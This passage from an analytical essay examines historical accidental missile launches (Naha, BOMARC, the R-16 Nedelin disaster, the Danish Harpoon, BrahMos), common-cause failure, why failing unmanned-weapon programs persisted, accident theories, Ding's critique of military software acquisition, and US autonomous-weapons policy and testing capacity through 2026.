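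In 1959, a Nike Hercules missile fired accidentally at Naha Air Base, killing one soldier at once and fatally injuring another, who died a week later, according to Zaha (2017), in *US Army veteran gives interview on 1959 Naha accidental nuke missile firing*. Two witnesses disagree about whether the test that should have prevented the firing detected a problem. Timothy Ryan, an ordnance soldier who had just left the launcher area, recalls hearing that the squib tester missed a short circuit in the launcher (*Nike Hercules Accident at Site 8 (Naha Air Base)*). Robert Roepke, who worked in missile maintenance, says in Zaha's companion article, *Former US soldier details account of 1959 Naha accidental nuke firing*, that he did the test himself and that the tester made a small sound that meant something was wrong. He recalls telling another soldier, "I don't think we should plug it in," and walking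 away moments before the booster fired.

The tester needed improving if Ryan is right, but if Roepke is, it worked and somebody connected the cable anyway during an alert. Roepke's account is first-hand but was given 58 years afterwards, while Ryan was repeating what others had told him. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* cites veterans who blamed stray voltage during a circuit test, which would fit either version.

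The Army recovered the missile in secret and forbade those involved from discussing the accident. It announced no details, so the public did not learn whether it changed its procedures.

### The BOMARC fire

The BOMARC was a long-range anti-aircraft missile that the US Air Force kept fuelled in individual shelters so that it could launch within two minutes. On 7 June 1960, a tank of high-pressure helium exploded inside a BOMARC in its shelter near McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey. The explosion, which did not involve the firing circuit, ruptured the missile's fuel tanks, and the fire destroyed the missile and its nuclear warhead.

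The warhead's high explosive burned without detonating, and nobody was hurt. But an early alarm described an "atomic warhead explosion", and the Air Force and the state police argued over who had caused the panic, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

According to the official summary quoted by The Broken Arrow Project, contamination stayed close to the weapon, apart from a strip about 100 feet long where the firefighters' water had drained. The Air Force fact sheet *BOMARC Facility Cleanup* (2006) says instead that the heat and the firefighting helped spread plutonium over seven acres. The nuclear safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion, as intended, but they could not keep plutonium inside a burning missile. The site stayed in operation until 1972.

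### The R-16 on its launch pad

A much worse accident happened that October at Tyuratam, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan now known as Baikonur. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted the new R-16 intercontinental missile to make its first flight before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the two days before the accident from documents and survivors' accounts.

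Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Its two propellants ignite on contact, so thin membranes kept them in their tanks until shortly before launch. When technicians sent a command to burst membranes in the second stage, a fault in the control panel burst some in the first stage instead. The corrosive propellants could now stay aboard for only two days. Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine fired on their own. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's website, engineers found that melted insulation had caused a short circuit.

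There was no procedure for draining the tanks, and a drained missile could not have flown again. The range commander later said that his team had proposed draining it anyway and that his superiors had refused. Technicians replaced the faulty parts on the fuelled missile.

By the evening of 24 October almost nothing stood between the propellants and the second-stage engine.

| Safeguard | Its state before the explosion |
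|---|---|
| Empty tanks | Full since the day before |
| Membranes in the second stage | Already burst, in preparation for launch |
| Electrical power off | Batteries in both stages already on |
| Sequencer (the switch that starts each system in turn) at zero | Left in its post-launch position after tests |
| Engine valve | Closed |
| People at a distance | About 250 around the missile |

Someone in the command bunker noticed that the sequencer was in the wrong position and asked whether to return it to zero, and someone else told him to go ahead. As the sequencer moved back, it passed the contact that opened the engine valve. The second stage lit at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, and its flame burned through the first-stage fuel tank directly below.

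The official list named 74 dead. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies outside the site, bringing the total to 92. Nedelin, who had been sitting 15 to 20 metres from the missile, was among the dead. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the true cause until 1989.

The investigating commission blamed the design of the control system, which allowed the valve to open during preparations. It added that there would have been no fire if the crew had reset the sequencer before switching on the batteries. Both findings are sound, since resetting the sequencer with the power on amounted to a command to fire. The commission called for more tests, better safety measures and a review of the order in which crews prepared the missile. It also wanted the damaged pad back in use within 10 to 15 days and another launch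 attempt in November.

### The key in the captain's safe

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile in the Kattegat, north of Zealand. It flew 34 kilometres, cut several power lines and exploded among holiday cottages at Lumsås. Johnny Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas* reports four cottages destroyed and about 130 damaged. *Missile 'error'*, a September 1982 item in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reports eight destroyed. A retired couple were at home about 100 metres from the explosion, but nobody was hurt.

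The warhead's safeguards prevent an explosion only before flight. This missile was flying, so the warhead armed as it would have in war.

Commander Henning Olsen, the Danish navy's leading expert on the system, had been testing it after replacing some parts. He admitted that he might have ignored blinking lights that should have made him stop. But according to the manual, no missile could launch without a special key in the control panel, and that key was in the captain's safe.

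The next day the navy's legal officer told Olsen that technical failure was to blame. A week later the head of the navy's materiel command blamed human error, and the defence minister soon did the same in public. An official court of inquiry then found Olsen alone responsible. After heavy criticism in the press, the government set up a second court, which reported in July 1984. Balsved writes that it again held Olsen guilty but reduced the charges against him "to almost nothing".

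By then the affair had reached parliament, and the official record, Folketingstidende, published the debate as *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (1984). Pelle Voigt, an opposition member, quoted a West German navy report on the navy's own tests: "Ignition of a non-preselected missile has been confirmed". He said that the testers had followed the manual. The minister replied that the Germans had described a weak point in the design, not a design fault. Voigt also claimed that the official explanation had changed after a visit from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, and the US Navy, who he said feared losing a sale to Greece. He offered no proof of this in the debate.

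Error by Olsen alone can hardly explain why the missile launched without its key. Either the equipment was defective or the manual was wrong, and he was responsible for neither. He may well have skipped steps, though, and a more careful man might have stopped in time. The American destroyer Coontz had also fired a Harpoon by accident during a similar test in July 1981. McDonnell Douglas then warned the US Navy that departing from the manual could cause a launch, but Balsved writes that the Danish navy knew nothing of the incident. The company eventually paid Denmark the amount the government had paid the cottage owners.

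The navy removed the ignition cables from all its Harpoons on the day of the accident. By the end of the year it had fitted a locked belt over each cable socket, and it later revised the manuals. The minister did not answer another member of parliament, Albrechtsen, who objected that crews would reconnect the cables in a crisis, when an accidental launch would be most dangerous.

### Three barriers and one cause

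Suppose that three barriers stand between a missile and an accidental launch, and that each fails once in 1,000 tests. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same test is

P = 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. If the Army had tested each of its 5,971 Nike Ajaxes once a month, it could have expected one accidental launch in about 14,000 years.

Now suppose that one in every hundred of those failures comes from something that disables all three barriers together, such as water in a box through which all three circuits run. Then

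P ≈ 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

which is 10,000 times higher. The same testing would produce about two accidental launches every three years. A fourth barrier wired through the same box would hardly change the result.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. The cause may be physical, like the rain at Fort Meade, or procedural. The crew removed most of the R-16's safeguards one after another to prepare for launch, and repairs continued even when only one valve remained as a safeguard.

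Safety barriers are less likely to fail together if they depend on different things. A short circuit, for example, does not affect a mechanical pin. But a single violent event can still imitate several of the signals needed to arm a weapon. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A report by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that one was virtually armed when it hit the ground, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The break-up had pulled that bomb from the aircraft much as a deliberate release would have.

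### The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. It hit no people or military targets, and Pakistan did not fire back. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* describes the missile as unarmed. India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, in a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

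Officials then blamed people instead of equipment, as had happened in Denmark. In August a court of inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022), and the government dismissed them.

The air force gave more details after one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reprints an Economic Times report on the air force's reply to the Delhi High Court. A mobile launcher was due to move by road as part of an inspection. The convoy commander failed to make sure that the "combat connectors" of all its missiles were unplugged from a junction box. The inquiry found that the combat crew knew this and did not stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching" the missile.

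Leaving a connector in its socket does not by itself launch a missile, so the wording suggests that someone also went through some or all of the firing steps, perhaps in a drill that would have been harmless with the missile unplugged. If so, the mistake closely resembles the one with the R-16's sequencer. Sharma alleged that two other officers had overridden on-screen warnings and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force denied that the more senior of the two was responsible for the unit's operations, and said that Sharma was inside the launcher and could have intervened.

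Outsiders cannot settle this, because the air force avoided a court martial partly to keep the details secret. If Sharma's account of the warnings is correct, the equipment detected the danger but still let the crew continue. A lock that prevented firing in transport mode would have been safer, though a crew under attack might need to override it. A government lawyer told the court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

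DefenceTalk's *Pentagon confirms accidental Patriot launch* (2007) reports the accidental launch of an American air defence missile. In August 2018 a Spanish fighter pilot on a NATO exercise mistakenly fired an air-to-air missile over Estonia. Searchers never recovered it. Estonia attributed the firing to a failure to follow safety rules, according to Forces News' *Missile Firing Error Due To 'Failure' To Comply With Safety Rules*.

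Denmark had another Harpoon scare in April 2024. During a test aboard the frigate Niels Juel, anchored at Korsør, the military announced that a missile's booster had activated and that nobody could switch it off. According to the NZ Herald, it warned that the missile might fly several kilometres. The authorities closed a busy shipping lane for some hours. Specialists later found that the booster had never been armed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Busy Shipping Lane off Denmark Closed Due to Malfunctioning Harpoon Missile*.

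No comparable launch from 2025 or 2026 seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since Roepke did not speak publicly about Naha until 2017. Armed forces are now putting missiles on uncrewed aircraft. In July 2026 the US Air Force test-fired one from an AI-enabled combat drone in California, with a person making the decision to fire, according to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026). On such a drone, that decision must reach the firing circuit through a radio link and software. The human decision is an independent barrier to unintended launch only if a software fault cannot produce the same signal.

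## Why failing programs continued

Most of the people who ran early unmanned weapons programs knew from launch records and any surviving wreckage how often the weapons failed. The programs continued anyway, some for years, for largely nontechnical reasons.

### The size of the prize

The US Army ordered its first 25 Kettering Bugs in January 1918, about eight months before the launches at Dayton, and one Army officer planned for as many as 100,000. The Bug later succeeded in 7 of 24 launches. At that rate, about 71,000 of the 100,000 would have failed, some presumably over Allied troops.

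Hopes for such weapons ran well ahead of results. Werrell quotes a newspaper of 1915 that called the flying bomb "likely to revolutionize modern warfare", and before the war ended an admirer had compared it in importance with the invention of gunpowder. Claims like these make a program very hard to stop. If another round of tests costs *C* and a working weapon would be worth *V*, it makes sense to carry on as long as

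p × V > C

where *p* is the chance that this round produces a working weapon. Every crash should lower *p*. But if an officer believes that *V* is a thousand times *C*, then *p* can fall to one in a thousand before he ought to give up, and if he expects a second gunpowder, hardly any number of crashes will change his mind.

He would have had some reason to think this way. Werrell's introduction cites a student of military technology who held that armed forces usually adopt better weapons slowly, however obvious their advantages. The money saved by cancelling a bad weapon is small compared with the risk of losing a war by cancelling a good one. But *V* is a guess, and it usually comes from people who want the program to continue.

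War makes delay more dangerous. Spaatz's headquarters ordered a flying bomb on 23 June 1944, and the first Aphrodite drones took off six weeks later, before anyone had flown one without a safety pilot. With V-1s landing on London, that haste was defensible. But urgency can't explain the Bug trials of 1919, because the war was over. Ten of the 14 launches failed, and the officer in charge still wrote a final report that skirted the failures.

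### Too few launches to prove anything

Fourteen launches is also a small sample. With four successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 8 to 58 percent. An officer's belief that the Bug was nearly ready was therefore not flatly inconsistent with the results.

A short series of tests will also usually produce something to show. If a weapon works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* launches is

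1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A weapon that works 30 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in six launches. Even one that works one time in twelve, like the Navy's flying bomb, has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in twelve launches. Each failure in such a series also tends to have its own explanation. The Navy blamed an engine, then a catapult, then an electrical fault, and each repair gave it a reason to try again.

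Secrecy made this worse by keeping out people who might have objected. The Army hid the fact that the Bug was unmanned, even telling an Ohio farmer that it had a pilot, so few outsiders could question its progress. Secrecy also stopped warnings from reaching other users of the same equipment. When a Danish frigate accidentally fired a Harpoon, the Danish navy did not know that an American destroyer had done the same 14 months earlier. There were sound reasons to hide an unfinished weapon from Germany or the Soviet Union, but the same rules kept friendly engineers from learning about its faults.

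### Easy trials and rising requirements

German bombardiers hit with about half of their glide bombs in operational trials, but in combat at most 11 percent of the bombs that responded to guidance did any damage. The TDR-1 drone performed well against a destroyer and a towed raft, which both stood out clearly against the sea. It then went to the Solomons to attack gun pits in the jungle.

It makes sense to start with easy trials, since a drone that cannot find a ship on a calm day is not ready to be tested against gunfire. The mistake is to use the scores from those trials to justify production. The US Navy made a similar mistake with DASH, its anti-submarine drone helicopter. It was refitting destroyers to carry DASH while the drone still had unsolved faults, and once the ships depended on it, cancelling the program would have left them with empty hangars.

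Requirements could also rise before the first version worked. In June 1950, when the smaller first version of the Snark had not yet made a successful flight, the US Air Force told Northrop that the missile must carry a heavier load, make a supersonic dash near the target and land within 1,500 feet of it half the time. Northrop had to design a bigger missile, which may have suited everyone for a while, because a missile still being designed could not fail a flight test. The Air Force raised the requirements because it expected Soviet defences to improve. Northrop never came near the required accuracy, and the Air Force relaxed the figure four years later.

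### The case for carrying on

Failed tests can be worth the money. The American copy of the V-1 failed in 8 of its first 10 launches, but about four in five later launches succeeded. Northrop tested the Snark's guidance system aboard crewed bombers, so it recovered the equipment after each test.

Some programs ended fairly quickly. The Army gave up the General Motors A-1 after 12 tests, and Spaatz halted Aphrodite after 19 drones. The Air Force cancelled the Navaho after its fourth flight, but the program cost over $700 million.

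The Navaho is also the best example of a failed program that produced something useful. Work on its booster led to the engines of the Redstone, Thor and Atlas missiles, and a version of its inertial navigator helped the submarine Nautilus cross beneath the North Pole in 1958. These benefits are a weak argument for continuing a failing missile, because the Air Force could have paid for the engine and the navigator without the rest. Spin-offs also mostly become clear afterwards, so no one could have counted on them when deciding whether to continue.

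A failed test is useful only if someone recovers enough information to find the cause and the result reaches a person who is able and willing to change the design or stop the work. The copied V-1 program seems to have met both conditions. The Bug program often met neither, so its last 14 launches, though inexpensive, are hard to defend as a cheap way to learn.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

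Most academic writing on accidents with dangerous technology starts from a disagreement between two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one of them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them, because the systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Their parts affect one another in ways that operators can't predict or even see, and one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in.

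Complexity grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere with each other, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. Engineers can test every part but not every pair in every condition.

Perrow argues that better management doesn't easily solve the problem. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that tightly coupled systems need central authority because small faults spread quickly, while complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand them. An organization can't fully meet both needs.

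High-reliability theory holds that some organizations can operate dangerous technology safely. Its supporters studied American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which have good safety records despite their very hazardous equipment. They attribute these records to experienced crews, a habit of learning from small failures, and a chain of command that lets a junior specialist take charge when he knows the most.

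The cases told so far give each theory some support.

| Case | Complex and tightly coupled? | Would a more reliable organization have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Navy flying bombs, 1917–18 | No, one part after another broke | Yes, by testing the airframe and catapult first |
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Yes, and the propellants set a two-day limit | Yes, by keeping people away from the pad |
| DASH, 1960s | Somewhat, but most losses came from failed electronics | Yes, Japan's navy flew six times as long per loss |
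| F/A-18 shot down by Patriot, 2003 | Yes, a false track, an ambiguous order and automatic mode combined | Perhaps, since another battery checked and held fire |
| Reaper at Kanoya, 2023 | Yes, the returning link cut the power during an automatic climb | Perhaps, but the drone stalled within four seconds |

Perrow's theory fits the recent cases much better than the old ones. He distinguished accidents caused by unexpected combinations of failures from those in which a part fails, and most early flying bomb accidents were of the second kind. A theory of rare coincidences isn't necessary to explain why a weapon failed in 28 of 36 launches.

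High-reliability theory accounts well for the gap between the Japanese and American DASH fleets, and for the Army's decision at White Sands in 1947 to stop firing after the Juárez crash until it had a proper safety system. Its idea that experienced people should be free to depart from procedure is harder to support. Army technicians did that when they wrapped string around the detonating cords of their Nike missiles, and inspectors found the fix on one missile in ten. The technicians were closest to the equipment and knew that the parts fitted badly, but they didn't know why the designers had left the gap.

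Neither theory is easy to disprove. Perrow says that accidents will happen sometimes, without saying how often, so a long safe record doesn't count heavily against him. Researchers tend to call an organization highly reliable after they have seen its record, and can withdraw the label after an accident. The theories are more useful as practical advice, but their advice conflicts. A high-reliability manager might add another safeguard, while Perrow would worry about the new part interacting with the rest, as a V-2's destruct charge did in 1951 when it went off six inches above the pad.

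### Ding's argument about software

Ding thinks both theories start too late because they mostly cover what the armed forces did after they got the equipment. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage, years before any crew used the system.

Ding criticizes "waterfall" development, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software in that order. Its users don't see it until near the end, when big changes cost too much. According to Ding, this causes accidents in three ways: the screens and controls confuse users, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late to fix them.

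His shortest example is the Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer stored a value that was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to

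3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction. Ding reports that they didn't hurry it to the batteries because they doubted that crews would run the computer so long without restarting it. This was hardly a freak combination of events. Somebody needed to ask the crews how long they left the computer on, because better discipline in the battery would not have revealed the error.

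The first of Ding's four main cases is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display gave the airliner's altitude but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. He told Ding that the Navy's review of the written requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

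Congress's auditors had also examined the Aegis tests before the shootdown and found that crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the next mock attack, partly because other aircraft left the area beforehand. The Navy's 153-page investigation report referred to the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA.

His second case is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because the money had already been spent.

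The third is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The crew steered the ship with touch screens, and in backup mode several stations could take control. The captain had grown used to backup mode because he didn't understand some of the automatic functions. The Navy had not consulted its human-factors experts when it modernized the system, and when it finally surveyed crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

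As a contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, which the Air Force planned with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. The software began to fail as the number of flights rose towards 2,627. Kessel Run's programmers talked to the planners using it and fixed it within 12 hours.

The Vincennes and Dhahran cases are persuasive because somebody identified the weakness before anyone died. The general claim is harder to establish. Ding says that military software typically comes from waterfall development. If so, most accidents involving military software will involve software built that way, even if the method does no harm. He would need to compare accident rates between systems built in different ways, but he has only one success, over 17 days, with a planning tool rather than a weapon. Ding acknowledges that limit and adds that frequent changes may be unsuitable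 for nuclear command systems.

He is still right that investigators seldom look at the purchase. This is also true for weapons with no software, such as DASH, which the Navy bought before it had finished development.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, such as homing missiles that attack only targets an operator has chosen.

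The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input. Its controls must be clear to trained operators and show what the system is doing. The department must also watch for changes in the design or conditions of use that call for new tests. A rule like that might have helped in 2003, when Patriot crews used settings meant for heavy missile attacks in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

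Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating conditions can restart the process. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than at people. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles appears to fall under this exception, but it would still have to pass the tests.

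The directive's stated aim is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks nobody meant to make. This is narrower than preventing all failures, since a missile that kept falling into empty sea would waste a great deal of money without attacking anything by mistake. The senior reviews take place before development and before fielding, and bad trials in between don't trigger another. The directive's policy section sets no maximum failure rate, but the directive requires the department's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

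The 2012 version of the policy, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error, malfunctions and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Anyone who worked on drones in 1944 would have been familiar with these. It also listed newer problems, such as coding errors and cyber attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the dangers and noted that it didn't radically change the original policy.

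The 2023 text was apparently still in force in early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version in March. On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but no updated directive seems to have become public since. The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI systems, so it leaves open how strict the new version will be.

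A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would prevent friendly fire if it shortened its testing. He also suggested that an enemy might provoke a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence authorization act for 2026, requires the secretary to give notice of waivers of the directive's rules.

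### The UN decision of November 2026

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. A diplomat from one of the countries in favour called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

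Some of the largest arms-producing countries opposed binding rules, so their own directives and test offices are likely to matter more than the Geneva text for the next few years.

### Whether testing has kept pace

Testing staff have not kept pace with American plans to buy autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation judges whether the weapons that office oversees have met the required standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services do have many testers of their own, but those testers belong to the organizations that want the weapons, as did the officer who wrote up the Bug trials.

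AI oversight has also been understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026. This is a policy office that doesn't run weapons tests, so the figure is weak evidence about staffing at test ranges.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to speed up purchasing by reforming the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on new guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. Faster programming could address Ding's complaint if crews can try early versions and programmers act on their feedback;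 otherwise, crews will only get unsuitable screens sooner.

The June memorandum also gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive but 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The new rules were therefore due a month before the methods for checking whether a weapon meets them.

Test time is harder to measure than staff, but the amount needed for rare errors is easy to calculate. If a system makes a certain error with probability *e* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than *e*, that chance has to fall to 5 percent, which takes about

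n ≈ 3 / e

trials without a single error. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. Patriot in 2003 would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 friendly sorties to keep friendly aircraft to 1 percent of its engagements. Proving that would take some 1.35 million sorties without a mistake, or nearly three years of flying at the pace of the invasion of Iraq.

No test range can provide that, so most of the trials have to be simulated. Simulated flights are cheap enough to run by the millions, but they contain only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The false missile track that led to Nathan White's death came from interference between radars, and the system would have passed every simulation that left out that interference.
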